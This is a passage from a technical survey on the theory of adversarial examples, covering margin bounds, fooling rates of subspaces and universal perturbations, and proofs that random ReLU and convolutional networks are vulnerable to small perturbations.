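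At s = 1 the slope is about −94, which has the wrong sign, so a step against the gradient leads away from the boundary. The first-order margin is 0.011, but the actual distance to the boundary is 0.99. Every condition in this section either fails or holds with constants too large to be useful, yet the function is an almost ideal example of the linear behaviour that was supposed to explain adversarial examples.

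What the function does have is a good linear approximation other than its tangent. Suppose that for some vector w and some error e smaller than f,

|f(x + u) − (f + w·u)| ≤ e for all steps u no longer than R.

A step of length s lowers f by at most |w|s + e, so the boundary is at least (f − e)/|w| away. A step of length (f + e)/|w| in the direction opposite w brings f to zero or below, so the boundary is at most (f + e)/|w| away, provided the step is within R. In the example, w = 1 and e = 0.02 put the boundary between 0.977 and 1.017 away. An attacker could find w by comparing values of f at points some distance apart, but the gradient at one point would not help.

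### What is sufficient and what is necessary

Either local flatness with θ < g or Lipschitz gradients with 2Lf ≤ g² is enough for the linear calculation to hold approximately, but the sine example shows that neither is necessary. The boundary can be close even if the function is not approximately linear, because a positive lower bound on the slope is enough to guarantee it. The boundary can also be close without that bound or a strong gradient at x. For example, 1 − 3s² has zero gradient at s = 0, so its first-order margin there is infinite, but its boundary is only 0.58 away.

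If a perturbation of length ε reduces f from its value at x to zero, then f falls at an average rate of at least f(x)/ε along the way. Some gradient within ε of x must therefore be at least f(x)/ε long, or come arbitrarily close to that length if the function has kinks. At the saturated input t = 10, this requires a slope of at least 0.05 somewhere between 0 and 10, and the slope does rise to 0.25 near the boundary. A short gradient at the input is therefore no evidence of robustness. It proves robustness only if the gradient stays short throughout the ball of radius ε around x.

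## Fooling many inputs with few directions

The bounds so far cover a single input and an attacker who can move it in any direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can query the network but cannot see its weights. Estimating the whole input gradient would take very many queries, so many methods search only a small set of directions, and they still work well. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates of an ImageNet image, out of about 150,000, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. They explain such results by combining the smoothness conditions with a measure of how much of the gradient lies in the directions available to the attacker.

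### The fooling rate of a subspace

Let V be a k-dimensional subspace of the input space that contains every perturbation the attacker may use. The fooling rate of V, written FR(V; ε), is the share of positive inputs x for which some v in V, of length at most ε, puts x + v in the negative class. This is the success rate of the best possible attack within these limits, so no real attack within them can have a higher one.

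With k = 1, the attacker uses multiples of a single vector for all inputs, which makes it a universal perturbation. This definition lets the attacker choose the sign and length for each input, whereas a stricter one requires adding the same vector every time. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) show in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that one direction can fool every input to a linear classifier, but a fixed vector moves only one of the two classes towards the boundary. Since the fooling rate covers a single predicted class, the two definitions agree for a linear classifier.

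Suppose f(x) = w·x − b with |w| = 1, and let Π_V be the orthogonal projection onto V. Among directions in V, f decreases fastest along −Π_V w, at the rate |Π_V w|. The fooling rate is therefore the share of positive inputs with f(x) ≤ ε|Π_V w|. Take standard Gaussian inputs with d = 784 and b = 0, and a 28-dimensional V for which |Π_V w| has the typical value √(28/784) ≈ 0.19. With a budget of ε = 5.3, perturbations in V fool 68% of the positive inputs, which have a length of about 28.

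### Viable subspaces

For a non-linear f, the gradient direction η(x) = ∇f(x)/|∇f(x)| varies between inputs. Dohmatob and colleagues call V adversarially (α, δ)-viable if

|Π_V η(x)| ≥ α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the positive inputs.

If V is random, the probability is taken over both x and V. The number α is the fraction of the gradient's length that V captures, so α = 1 when V is the whole input space.

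If V is orthogonal to the gradient at x, no small step within V changes f to first order, so the linear calculation doesn't guarantee that an attack within V will succeed. A larger step within V can still reach the boundary. For example, the gradient of f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + x₁ − x₂² at the origin points along the x₁ axis, but a step of length 1 along the x₂ axis reaches the boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues' 2022 claim that no perturbation within V can bring x closer to the boundary is therefore false in general. The version published at AISTATS in 2023 adds the missing condition that f is convex. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so f(x + v) ≥ f(x) > 0 for every v orthogonal to the gradient.

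### Two lower bounds

The distance bounds for a single input carry over to subspaces almost unchanged. At a positive input x, write f for f(x), g for |∇f(x)|, m = f/g for the first-order margin and p for |Π_V ∇f(x)|, the steepest slope available within V. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, a step of length s against Π_V ∇f(x) leaves the function at no more than

f − ps + Ls²/2.

If 2Lf ≤ p², this expression reaches zero at some s no larger than 2f/p. Now suppose that V captures at least α of the gradient at x, so that p ≥ αg, and that g ≥ β. Then 2f/p ≤ 2m/α, and a budget of ε is enough whenever m ≤ αε/2. The condition 2Lf ≤ p² follows from this if ε ≤ αβ/L. At most a share δ of the positive inputs lack the alignment, and at most a share γ lack the strong gradient. Therefore

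FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m(X) ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ, for ε ≤ αβ/L,

where P is the probability over positive inputs. For a random V, the bound applies to the fooling rate averaged over V.

The limit on ε is necessary. Suppose the negative class is the unit disc, with f(x) = (|x|² − 1)/2, and the attacker can only move horizontally. At the point (5, 2), the gradient's horizontal component is 93% of its length, and without the limit the argument would imply that the attack succeeds at ε = 5.6. But the horizontal line through that point passes above the disc, so the attack fails for every ε.

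For convex f, the fooling rate also has an upper bound. Since f(x + v) ≥ f − p|v|, the attacker needs a step of at least f/p. If V never captures more than a fraction α̃ of the gradient, the fooling rate is at most P(m(X) ≤ α̃ε). Dohmatob and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching, but they differ by a factor of 2 in ε.

Under local flatness, with tolerance θ and radius R, the same step leaves the function at no more than f − ps + θs, provided that s ≤ R. This reaches zero at s = f/(p − θ), and

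f/(p − θ) ≤ m/(α − θ/g) ≤ m/(α − θ/β).

It follows that

FR(V; ε) ≥ P(m(X) ≤ ᾱε) − δ − γ, with ᾱ = α − θ/β,

for ε ≤ R and α > θ/β.

The theorem in the 2022 text has a different constant, ᾱ = 1 − θ/(αβ), although its proof leads to α − θ/β. The printed value is the correct one divided by α, so it is too large whenever α < 1. A half-space with |w| = 1, θ = 0 and α = 0.5 is a counterexample. An input with margin 0.8ε is then 1.6ε from the boundary along V, so a perturbation of size ε in V cannot fool the classifier, but the printed constant is 1, which implies that it can. The paper checks tightness with the subspace spanned by w, for which α = 1 and the two formulas agree. The AISTATS version states the constant correctly.

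The correct constant also shows that an attacker restricted to a subspace needs a flatter function. In the full input space, θ only has to be smaller than β, but in a subspace it has to be smaller than αβ.

### Random subspaces

By symmetry, projecting a fixed vector onto a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, a fraction k/d of its squared length, so the typical alignment is √(k/d). With k = 100 and d = 784, the alignment is 10/28 ≈ 0.36, so the attacker needs about 2.8 times the budget of an unrestricted attack. The table gives other values for d = 784. Its last column follows from the condition 2Lf ≤ p², where p² shrinks in proportion to k/d.

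| k | Typical α | Budget, relative to an unrestricted attack | L must be smaller by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 28 | 784 |
| 28 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 196 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 784 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Curvature counts twice against this attacker, because the slope along V is gentler and the step is longer.

Dohmatob and colleagues use a concentration inequality to bound the alignment from below. A random subspace is (√(k/d) − t, 2e^(−t²d/2))-viable for any t between 0 and √(k/d). For k = 100 and t = 0.1, this guarantees an alignment of at least 0.26 with δ = 0.04, which gives a budget factor of 3.9. The bound is loose here, because the alignment has a standard deviation of only about 0.024 and nearly always lies between 0.29 and 0.43.

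Very small random subspaces are harder to cover with this theory. Dohmatob and colleagues apply the local-flatness theorem to sufficiently wide ReLU networks with random hidden weights, whose gradients are nearly constant around each input. This corollary assumes that α stays above a fixed constant as d grows, but a random subspace of √d dimensions has α = d^(−1/4), which tends to zero faster than their estimate of θ/β. The 2022 text still lists such subspaces among the consequences of its results, with a budget of about d^(1/4). The claim is correct for linear classifiers, but proving it for random ReLU networks would require a better flatness estimate.

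Experiments on trained networks support the scaling with √(k/d). In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet, drawing a new random subspace for every image. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the size limit after each one. When they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, the success curves for different k nearly coincided when plotted against ε√(k/d). When they instead limited the change to each pixel and let the attacker alter only k random pixel values, the curves coincided when plotted against ε·k/d. Both rules follow if the classifier is linear, and *Robustness of classifiers* had already derived the Euclidean one for boundaries of limited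 curvature.

The agreement is good evidence that the distance to the boundary depends on k as it would for a linear function. But Godfrey and colleagues left the shape of the common curve free, so their test does not show that the first-order margin predicts the distance itself. PGD also recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a gradient that changes direction.

### Leading gradient directions

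An attacker who knows something about the gradients can choose a much better subspace. Let Σ be the average of η(x)η(x)ᵀ over the positive inputs. Its eigenvalues are non-negative and add up to 1, because each η(x) has length 1. Let V be the span of the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues, and let s_k be the sum of those eigenvalues. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that V is (α, δ)-viable for every α below √s_k, with

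δ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

For the proof, let Z = |Π_V η(X)|. The mean of Z² is s_k, and Z² never exceeds 1, so if s_k is close to 1, Z² cannot often be small. More exactly, the indicator of the event Z ≥ α is at least (Z² − α²)/(1 − α²), and taking averages gives the result.

For example, if ten directions hold 90% of the total, at least 87% of the inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more with their span. A random subspace of the MNIST image space typically needs 196 dimensions to reach that alignment. The advantage depends on a few eigenvalues being much larger than the rest (a spiked spectrum). If all the eigenvalues are equal, s_k = k/d and the leading directions are no better than random ones. For a universal perturbation, the bound is strong only if a single eigenvalue is close to 1. With s_1 = 0.5 and α = 0.4, it covers only 40% of the inputs.

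Dohmatob and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, and in their experiments they subtract the mean gradient direction before computing Σ. The theorem still holds with this change but can become much weaker. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so subtracting the mean leaves a matrix of zeros and removes the one direction that fools every input.

In a random ReLU network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the leading direction has an explicit formula. Since max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2, a network of width n is

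f(x) = ½ u·x + (1/(2√n)) · Σ a_ℓ |w_ℓ · x|, with u = (1/√n) · Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ.

The first term contributes the same vector, u/2, to the gradient at every input. If the weights are independent with mean zero and the network is wide, the second term contributes a vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to u. The gradient's component along u therefore has about 1/√2, or 71%, of the gradient's length at a typical input. To the extent that the network is flat, an attacker can use this one direction for all inputs with a perturbation only about 1.4 times as large as an unrestricted attack needs. For d = 784, a random direction would require a perturbation 28 times as large as the unrestricted one.

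Trained networks also have directions that change their predictions on many inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced an algorithm that finds such a direction by going through a set of images. Whenever the current vector fails to fool the network on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra perturbation that does, while keeping the total within a fixed length. On six ImageNet networks, vectors about 4% as long as the average image changed the predicted label of 82% to 90% of the validation images. On CaffeNet, one of the six, a random vector of the same length changed only 10% of the labels.

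To find out why, the researchers computed the shortest perturbation that fooled CaffeNet on each of many images and collected the directions in a matrix. Its singular values decayed quickly, as they would in a spiked spectrum. A random vector from the span of the top 100 singular vectors fooled the network on 38% of new images. This understates the fooling rate of the subspace, because a random vector in 100 dimensions typically has only a tenth of the effect on f that the best vector in the subspace has for a given image.

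Attackers can find useful subspaces without access to the target's gradients. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on gradients from a different model and different data. Confining several black-box attacks to the subspace it learned made them succeed more often and with fewer queries. They also show theoretically that in a classifier with C classes, the gradient at any one point lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. This subspace can be different at every point, so the result does not explain why inputs share directions.

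### Predicted and measured fooling rates

Dohmatob and colleagues compared their bounds with attacks on three binary classifiers with 784 inputs. Two were ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. One kept its random initial weights, and the other was a random-features network, in which only the output layer is trained. Both took Gaussian inputs, with labels that depended on a single coordinate. The third classifier was LeNet, a small convolutional network, which they trained fully to separate the MNIST digits 0 and 8. They attacked each classifier in random subspaces of several dimensions and repeated the experiment five times.

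The measured fooling rate, plotted against ε, was higher than the predicted lower bound in every case. The same was true of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and of a LeNet trained on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained LeNet had a slightly lower fooling rate than the ordinary LeNet.

In another experiment, they computed Σ from 1,000 inputs and used its top eigenvector as a universal perturbation on separate test data. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others in every model, and the fooling rate rose rapidly with ε and again stayed above the bound. For the two networks with 100 hidden neurons, some concentration is unavoidable because every gradient is a combination of the same 100 weight vectors and so lies in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions.

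To compute the predicted curves, Dohmatob and colleagues set θ = 0 and R = ∞, which reduces the bound to P(m(X) ≤ αε) − δ − γ. This simplified bound is proven only for functions whose gradient is exactly constant, and they report no measurement of θ for the networks they attacked. The results show that the linear prediction did not overstate the attacker's success, but they do not show that the gradients were nearly constant.

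A single-step attack would have been more informative on that point, since its success depends more directly on the gradient at the input. The attack is described as the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, in the 2022 text, but as PGD in the AISTATS version. Dohmatob and colleagues attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to using only first-order information, and think the bounds may be too conservative for exact estimates.

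### When curvature helps the attacker

First-order bounds don't account for curvature, which can help the attacker. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues analysed universal perturbations with both flat and curved models of the decision boundary, in a paper also titled *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations*. They scaled distances so that every input is 1 away from the boundary.

In the flat model, suppose that the directions perpendicular to the boundary near the inputs all lie in an m-dimensional subspace. Then some vector in that subspace, with length √(em)/δ times the distance to the boundary, fools at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs if the attacker may choose its sign. The proof draws a random vector of this length from the subspace. For each input, adding the vector crosses the boundary with probability at least 1 − δ, so at least one vector must fool that fraction of the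 inputs. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the length is 165 times the distance to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that the flat model does not fully explain why small universal perturbations exist in deep networks.

In the curved model, the boundary bends towards the inputs with curvature at least κ in most directions of an m-dimensional subspace. A fixed vector then fools almost a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs if its length is

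κ⁻¹ √(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + κ^(−1/2).

With κ = 0.1 and the same m and δ, this is only 5.6. The result requires only that inputs share the directions in which the boundary curves towards them, and assumes nothing about the gradients' directions.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such directions in a LeNet trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged the curvature of the decision boundary near 100 training images and took the directions in which the boundary curved most strongly towards the images. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images, though they were only a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool it on most images. Vectors from the subspace spanned by normals to the boundary fooled it on fewer images.

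This is consistent with the theorems of Dohmatob and colleagues, which give lower bounds on the fooling rate. The bounds depend on the size of L but not on the sign of the curvature, so they assume the worst case for the attacker, in which the boundary bends away from the inputs. When it bends towards them, the real fooling rate can be far higher than the bound. The LeNet experiment suggests that this happens in practice, at least in a small network and at budgets about ten times the distance to the boundary. Assuming a constant gradient over such distances is much stronger than assuming one over the first-order margin.

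### Compact regions without smoothness

The 2022 text also contains a theorem, absent from the AISTATS version, that assumes nothing about the gradient. It assumes instead that the positive region is compact (closed and bounded) and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over it.

Suppose first that the region is a ball of radius 1, and add a vector of length ε to every point. The points that stay inside lie in the overlap of two balls whose centres are ε apart. This overlap fits in a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4), so it contains at most a fraction (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2) ≤ e^(−dε²/8) of the original ball's volume. For d = 784 and ε = 0.2, at least 98% of the points leave the region whichever direction the vector has, so a random direction works as well as any other. This happens because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface.

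For a general compact region, Dohmatob and colleagues use the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality, which implies that, among all regions of a given volume, a ball overlaps most on average with randomly shifted copies of itself. The ball is therefore the hardest case for the attacker. If R is the radius of the ball with the same volume as the region, some direction has a fooling rate of at least 1 − e^(−dε²/(32R²)). For a cube with sides of length a, R is about a√(d/(2πe)). The paper gives twice this value, which would overstate the attacker's required budget by a factor of two.

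The assumptions require a bounded region, which excludes many classifiers. A half-space is unbounded, and so is the positive region of any ReLU network without bias terms, because multiplying an input by a positive number does not change the sign of f. For images, one can restrict the region to permitted pixel values, but the uniform distribution is still unrealistic. If the images of each class filled a compact region uniformly, a typical random vector 4% as long as the images would move more than 99.9% of ImageNet images out of their class, whereas the measured share for CaffeNet was 10%. Dohmatob and colleagues conjecture that a density with a positive lower bound on the region would be enough, but natural images are unlikely to satisfy that condition either, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise.

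## Why networks with random weights have nearly constant gradients

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its predicted classes carry no meaning. But most networks start their training in this state, and for such networks researchers can prove that gradients are strong and nearly constant instead of assuming it. Bubeck and colleagues gave the simplest proof of this kind. They studied the network with one hidden layer introduced earlier,

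f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x),

in which each hidden weight vector w_ℓ has d independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, and each output weight a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is any fixed vector of length √d. Only the weights are random, so the proof needs no assumption about what images or other data look like.

### Value, gradient and curvature at one input

Each sum w_ℓ·x is a standard Gaussian number, as in the linear case. The output f(x) is the sum of k terms of size about 1 with random signs, divided by √k. The signs are independent, so the products of different terms average to zero, and the mean of f(x)² is E[ψ(X)²], where X is a standard Gaussian. For ReLU this mean is 1/2, so |f(x)| is typically about 0.71, regardless of k and d.

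The input gradient is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ ψ'(w_ℓ · x) w_ℓ.

Each w_ℓ has length close to 1, so by the same argument the mean of |∇f(x)|² is about E[ψ'(X)²]. For ReLU this is again 1/2, so the gradient has length about 0.71.

The attack also requires that the gradient is rarely much shorter than this. This is hard to prove because the factor ψ'(w_ℓ·x) depends on the same weights as the vector w_ℓ that it multiplies. Bubeck and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring the component of the gradient along x. Perpendicular components of a Gaussian vector are independent, so the rest of w_ℓ is independent of w_ℓ·x. Once the values w_ℓ·x are fixed, the rest of the gradient is a Gaussian vector in d − 1 dimensions, and its length is rarely far from its typical value when d is large.

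For a smooth activation, the curvature of f along a unit vector u is

uᵀ∇²f(x)u = (1/√k) · Σ a_ℓ ψ''(w_ℓ · x)(w_ℓ · u)².

Here w_ℓ·u is typically of size 1/√d and its square of size 1/d, so the curvature in any fixed direction is of order 1/d. The norm of the Hessian is the largest curvature over all directions. It is about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, if the network has at least about d hidden neurons, and about 1/√k if it has fewer.

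Since f and |∇f| are of order 1 and L is of order 1/√d, the ratio 2Lf/|∇f|² is also of order 1/√d. The Lipschitz-gradient condition therefore holds in high dimension, and the true distance to the boundary approaches the first-order margin. By the one-step lemma, a single gradient step of length about 1 then changes the class. Bubeck and colleagues prove this for every non-constant ψ that is Lipschitz and has a Lipschitz derivative. If k exceeds a constant times log³(1/γ) and d exceeds a constant times log(k/γ)·log(1/γ), the step succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ and its length is at most a constant times √log(1/γ).

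This probability is over the random weights, for one fixed input. Daniely and Schacham point out that Markov's inequality extends such a result to many inputs. If the attack fails with probability at most 1% at each input, then at least 90% of networks are vulnerable at 90% or more of the inputs, for any input distribution that does not depend on the weights. They also stress that the cause here is the network. Theorems based on the geometry of the input distribution, like the one for compact regions, apply to every classifier, so they do not explain why people can sort the same images without being fooled.

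### From one direction to all directions

The proofs rest on Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms with mean zero can stray. With probability at least 1 − γ,

Σ X_ℓ ≤ σ√(2k log(1/γ)) + c log(1/γ),

where σ bounds the typical size of a term and c controls its rare large values. Applied to the output of a wide ReLU network, the inequality shows that |f(x)| stays below about 3.3 with a probability of 99%. A much smaller failure probability costs little, because γ enters only through its logarithm.

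This matters for the Hessian because the bound must hold in infinitely many directions at once. The standard method is to choose a finite set of directions, called an ε-net, such that every direction lies within ε of a member. In d dimensions, such a net has about e^(Cd) members, where C depends on ε. If the bound fails at each member with probability at most e^(−2Cd), it fails somewhere on the net with probability at most e^(−Cd). Requiring such a small failure probability at each member raises log(1/γ) to the order of d, so the curvature bound grows from 1/d to √d/d = 1/√d, as stated above.

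Bubeck and colleagues apply the method directly to the change in the gradient, with a net that covers both the step δ and the direction in which they measure the change. They find that, with high probability, every δ no longer than R satisfies

|∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)| ≤ 20RL_ψ(√(log(k/γ)/d) + log(1/γ)/√k),

where L_ψ is the Lipschitz constant of ψ' and R is at least 1. This is local flatness around x, with an explicit tolerance.

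The width k appears inside a logarithm because the proof relies on a crude bound between the points of the net. This bound grows like √k, so wider networks need a finer net. As a result, the theorem covers only networks whose width is subexponential in d. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that a more direct argument might remove this limit for smooth activations.

### Three distance scales

How f behaves around x depends on the length of δ relative to √d, the length of the input. Bubeck and colleagues call lengths comparable to √d the macroscopic scale, where f may be complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, δ is much shorter than √d, and f is essentially linear because the gradient changes by much less than its own length. The decision boundary is at a distance of about 1, well within this range. ReLU networks have a third, microscopic scale, at distances much smaller than 1, where single neurons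 switch on and off and the gradient jumps.

The gradient of a ReLU network is the sum of a_ℓw_ℓ/√k over the active neurons, those with w_ℓ·x > 0. When one neuron switches on or off, the gradient jumps by a vector of length about 1/√k, which is small in a wide network.

Whether the gradient stays nearly constant at the mesoscopic scale depends on how many neurons switch. A step δ of length R perpendicular to x changes the input's direction by an angle of about R/√d. A random hyperplane through the origin separates the old and new inputs with a probability equal to this angle divided by π. For d = 784 and R = 1, this probability is 1.1%, so about 114 neurons switch in a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, and each changes the gradient by about 0.01.

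These changes have random signs and nearly perpendicular directions, so their total is only about √114 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11, or 15% of the gradient's length. If they all pointed the same way, the total would exceed the gradient's length. The estimated relative change is √(R/(π√d)) for any large width k, which falls to 4% for images of ImageNet size. It shrinks like d^(−1/4), more slowly than the d^(−1/2) of a smooth activation, so ReLU networks need a higher dimension to become equally flat.

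The estimate applies to a step chosen without knowledge of the weights, whereas an attacker chooses δ by looking at them. Bubeck and colleagues therefore need a net again, but they can't use their bound for smooth activations between its points, because ReLU's derivative jumps. They show that at most 4d neurons switch on or off in a tiny ball around any point of the net. This is plausible because, for weights in general position, fewer than d of the hyperplanes w_ℓ·x = 0 pass through any non-zero point. Any group of 4d neurons contributes at most about √(d/k) to the gradient, up to logarithmic factors. That is small only if the network has many more neurons than inputs, so the theorem for ReLU requires k to be at least a constant times d log²d. It also requires k to be below roughly exp(d^0.24).

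These conditions are asymptotic. With all the unspecified constants set to 1, no width satisfies both at d = 784. But in experiments, the result held for far smaller networks. Bubeck and colleagues drew random inputs and weights and searched along the gradient for the smallest step that changed the sign of f. Once d and k both exceeded about 50, they found such a step for every sample. The average gradient length and step multiplier hardly depended on d or k.

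### Inputs nearly perpendicular to the gradient

ReLU networks without bias terms have a property that makes the first-order margin easy to interpret. Multiplying the input by a positive number c multiplies the output by c, so f(cx) = c·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

wherever the gradient exists. The first-order margin is therefore

|f(x)|/|∇f(x)| = |x|·|cos φ|,

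where φ is the angle between the input and the gradient. To first order, such a network is vulnerable at x exactly when the gradient is nearly perpendicular to x.

Bartlett and colleagues show that, in a fully connected network with random Gaussian weights, each neuron is active at a fixed input with probability one half, independently of the others. The gradient therefore points in a uniformly random direction. As a result, the first-order margin has almost the same distribution as for a random linear function, and is below 2 about 95% of the time.

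The identity does not depend on the weights being random, so it also holds after training. A bias-free ReLU network can have a large first-order margin only if training turns its gradient towards or away from the input. For an input of length 28 and a margin of 3, the angle between the gradient and the input is still 84 degrees.

With bias terms, the identity becomes f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + a(x), where a(x) is a remainder. *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2023) finds that in very wide random networks, at any fixed input, the gradient's entries and the remainder are independent Gaussians whose distributions do not depend on the input. In a ReLU network with ten hidden layers, He initialisation and bias variance 0.01, the gradient has length about 1 and the remainder has variance 0.05, so biases of this size hardly change the margin.

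Their formulas also cover residual networks, where shortcuts add each layer's input to its output. With the same weight variance, each layer doubles the mean square of the gradient, so after ten layers the gradient is about 32 times as long. But the output grows by nearly the same factor, so the first-order margin stays close to 1. These distributions describe one input at a time and do not show how the gradient changes nearby, though Kumano and colleagues separately report that a single gradient step can change the class.

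Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries in trained networks. This sum also grows like √d at initialisation, because a gradient of length 1 has d entries of about 1/√d each. They proved this for many standard architectures and found that the layout of the connections does not matter. They also suggest that trained networks may return to gradients of this kind away from the training data, which would make the random case relevant to test images.

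### Several hidden layers

Daniely and Schacham had already treated deeper ReLU networks, but only those of constant depth in which each layer has a vanishing fraction of the previous layer's neurons. They proved that, with probability tending to 1, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) changes the sign of f within a distance of |x|/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

Their proof gives a lower bound on the gradient's length, as in the existence theorem described earlier, but does not show that the gradient is nearly constant. The gradient at any input is the product of the weight matrices, with the columns for inactive neurons set to zero. A random matrix that reduces the dimension sharply still maps the unit ball onto a set containing a ball of some fixed radius c, even if it loses a large share of its columns. Over a distance of order √log d, only about log d of the clearly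 active neurons in each layer can switch off, so enough columns remain at every point within that distance. With t weight matrices, the gradient then has length at least c^t at all of these points. Since |f(x)| is at most √log d with high probability, the flow reaches the boundary within a distance of c^(−t)·√log d. The lower bound does not guarantee that a single straight step succeeds.

Bartlett and colleagues proved the single-step result for ReLU networks of constant depth under a much weaker condition on the widths. The width of the narrowest layer, counting the input as a layer, must be at least some power of the logarithm of the largest width. This holds in high dimension if all widths are polynomially related. The result also covers the range around k ≈ d that the earlier two-layer theorems left out.

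Their proof splits the change in the gradient between x and a nearby point y into one term per hidden layer. Each term is the product of the gradient from that layer to the output at x, the change in the layer's pattern of active neurons, and the gradient from the input to that layer at y. To bound the terms for all y in a ball, they again use nets, but place each net in the narrowest layer up to that point, the bottleneck. If an early layer has only 50 neurons, all later layers depend on just those 50 numbers, so a net in 50 dimensions is enough. The bottleneck also limits the result, because they prove near-linearity in a ball whose radius is proportional to √d_min, where d_min is the smallest width, rather than √d.

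This proof involves very large powers of logarithms. Even for one hidden layer, the proof assumes d_min ≥ (C log d_max)^240, where d_max is the largest width. Apart from trivially small cases, if C = 1 and all widths equal d, this condition holds only once d has nearly 800 digits. The theorem therefore establishes what happens in the limit as networks grow, and evidence at practical sizes comes from experiments. Bubeck and colleagues repeated their search in networks with up to six hidden layers and again had a 100% success rate, though deeper networks needed larger values of d and k.

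### No upper limit on the width

The upper bounds on width were awkward because much of the theory of neural networks concerns the limit of infinite width, where a random network becomes a Gaussian process. They left open whether exponentially wide networks might be more robust than less wide ones. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they are not, for fully connected networks of constant depth whose widths all tend to infinity, however fast they grow. The activation only has to be continuous and non-constant, with a derivative that exists almost everywhere, is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

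Montanari and Wu reach this result by proving less about the gradient. The earlier single-step proofs control f in a whole ball around x, while theirs controls it only at the point where the step ends. The step δ depends on the weights, so f(x + δ) is not the output of a random network at an independent input. They handle this dependence by Gaussian conditioning. The gradient of a two-layer network depends on the hidden weights only through their components along x and one weighted sum of their perpendicular components. The rest of the weight matrix remains random and independent of what the attacker has used, so its effect can be computed as if the attacker had never seen it.

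For a network with one hidden layer, the calculation shows how a small step has a large effect. Suppose that the step is s times the gradient. It moves the input of each hidden neuron by random noise of order s/√d and by a systematic shift of order s/√k, which has the sign that brings f closer to zero. If k is larger than d, the shift is smaller than the noise. But the k shifts all work together, and with output weights of order 1/√k they change f by a constant amount,

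s·E[ψ'(X)²],

while the noise largely cancels and changes f by only about s/√d. The sign flips once s exceeds |f(x)|/E[ψ'(X)²]. For the probability of success to tend to 1, s must grow with d, but it may grow as slowly as one likes. If ψ is Lipschitz, Montanari and Wu also bound the probability of failure, with terms that shrink like d^(−1/4) and k^(−1/4).

The scale of the input matters for such general activations. If ψ(t) = max(0, t − 1) and the norm of x is much smaller than √d, hardly any neuron receives a sum above 1, and small changes to the input leave the output at zero. ReLU avoids this problem because multiplying its input by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant.

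### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the image. The full weight matrix of such a layer repeats the same random numbers many times, so proofs that need independent entries do not apply. Daniely (2025) avoided gradients altogether in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*.

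Let the input have n positions with c channels each, so that d = nc. Applying the same rotation to the c-dimensional vector at every position does not change the distribution of the network, because Gaussian weights have no preferred direction. If a sizeable fraction of the rotated copies of x falls in each class, an isoperimetric inequality for rotations implies that nearly all copies lie close to both classes. By symmetry, x is as likely as any other copy to be close to both, so it probably is.

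If the activations are odd functions, such as tanh, and c is even, each class receives exactly half of the copies. Then only the first layer must be random, and the later layers may have any depth, width and weights. For ReLU, Daniely proves the balance between the classes for networks of constant depth. The proof assumes that all layers are random and that both c and the number of channels in each layer grow faster than log(nc).

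For odd activations the bound has explicit constants. Unless f(x) is exactly zero, an input of the other class exists within a distance of

τ·|x|_sp/√(c − 2), with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32),

where |x|_sp is the spectral norm of x, written as a c × n matrix. This norm equals |x| if the vectors at all positions are parallel, and can be as small as |x|/√min(c, n) if they vary a lot. In the worst case the guaranteed distance is thus about |x|/√c, not |x|/√(nc). Neighbouring positions of a natural image tend to be similar, which pushes the bound towards the worst case, and a colour photograph has only three channels, far too few for the bound to be useful. Even for a fully connected network (n = 1) with 784 inputs, a 95% guarantee requires τ ≈ 10.9 and a perturbation 39% as long as the input. The proof also gives the attacker no method for finding the perturbation.

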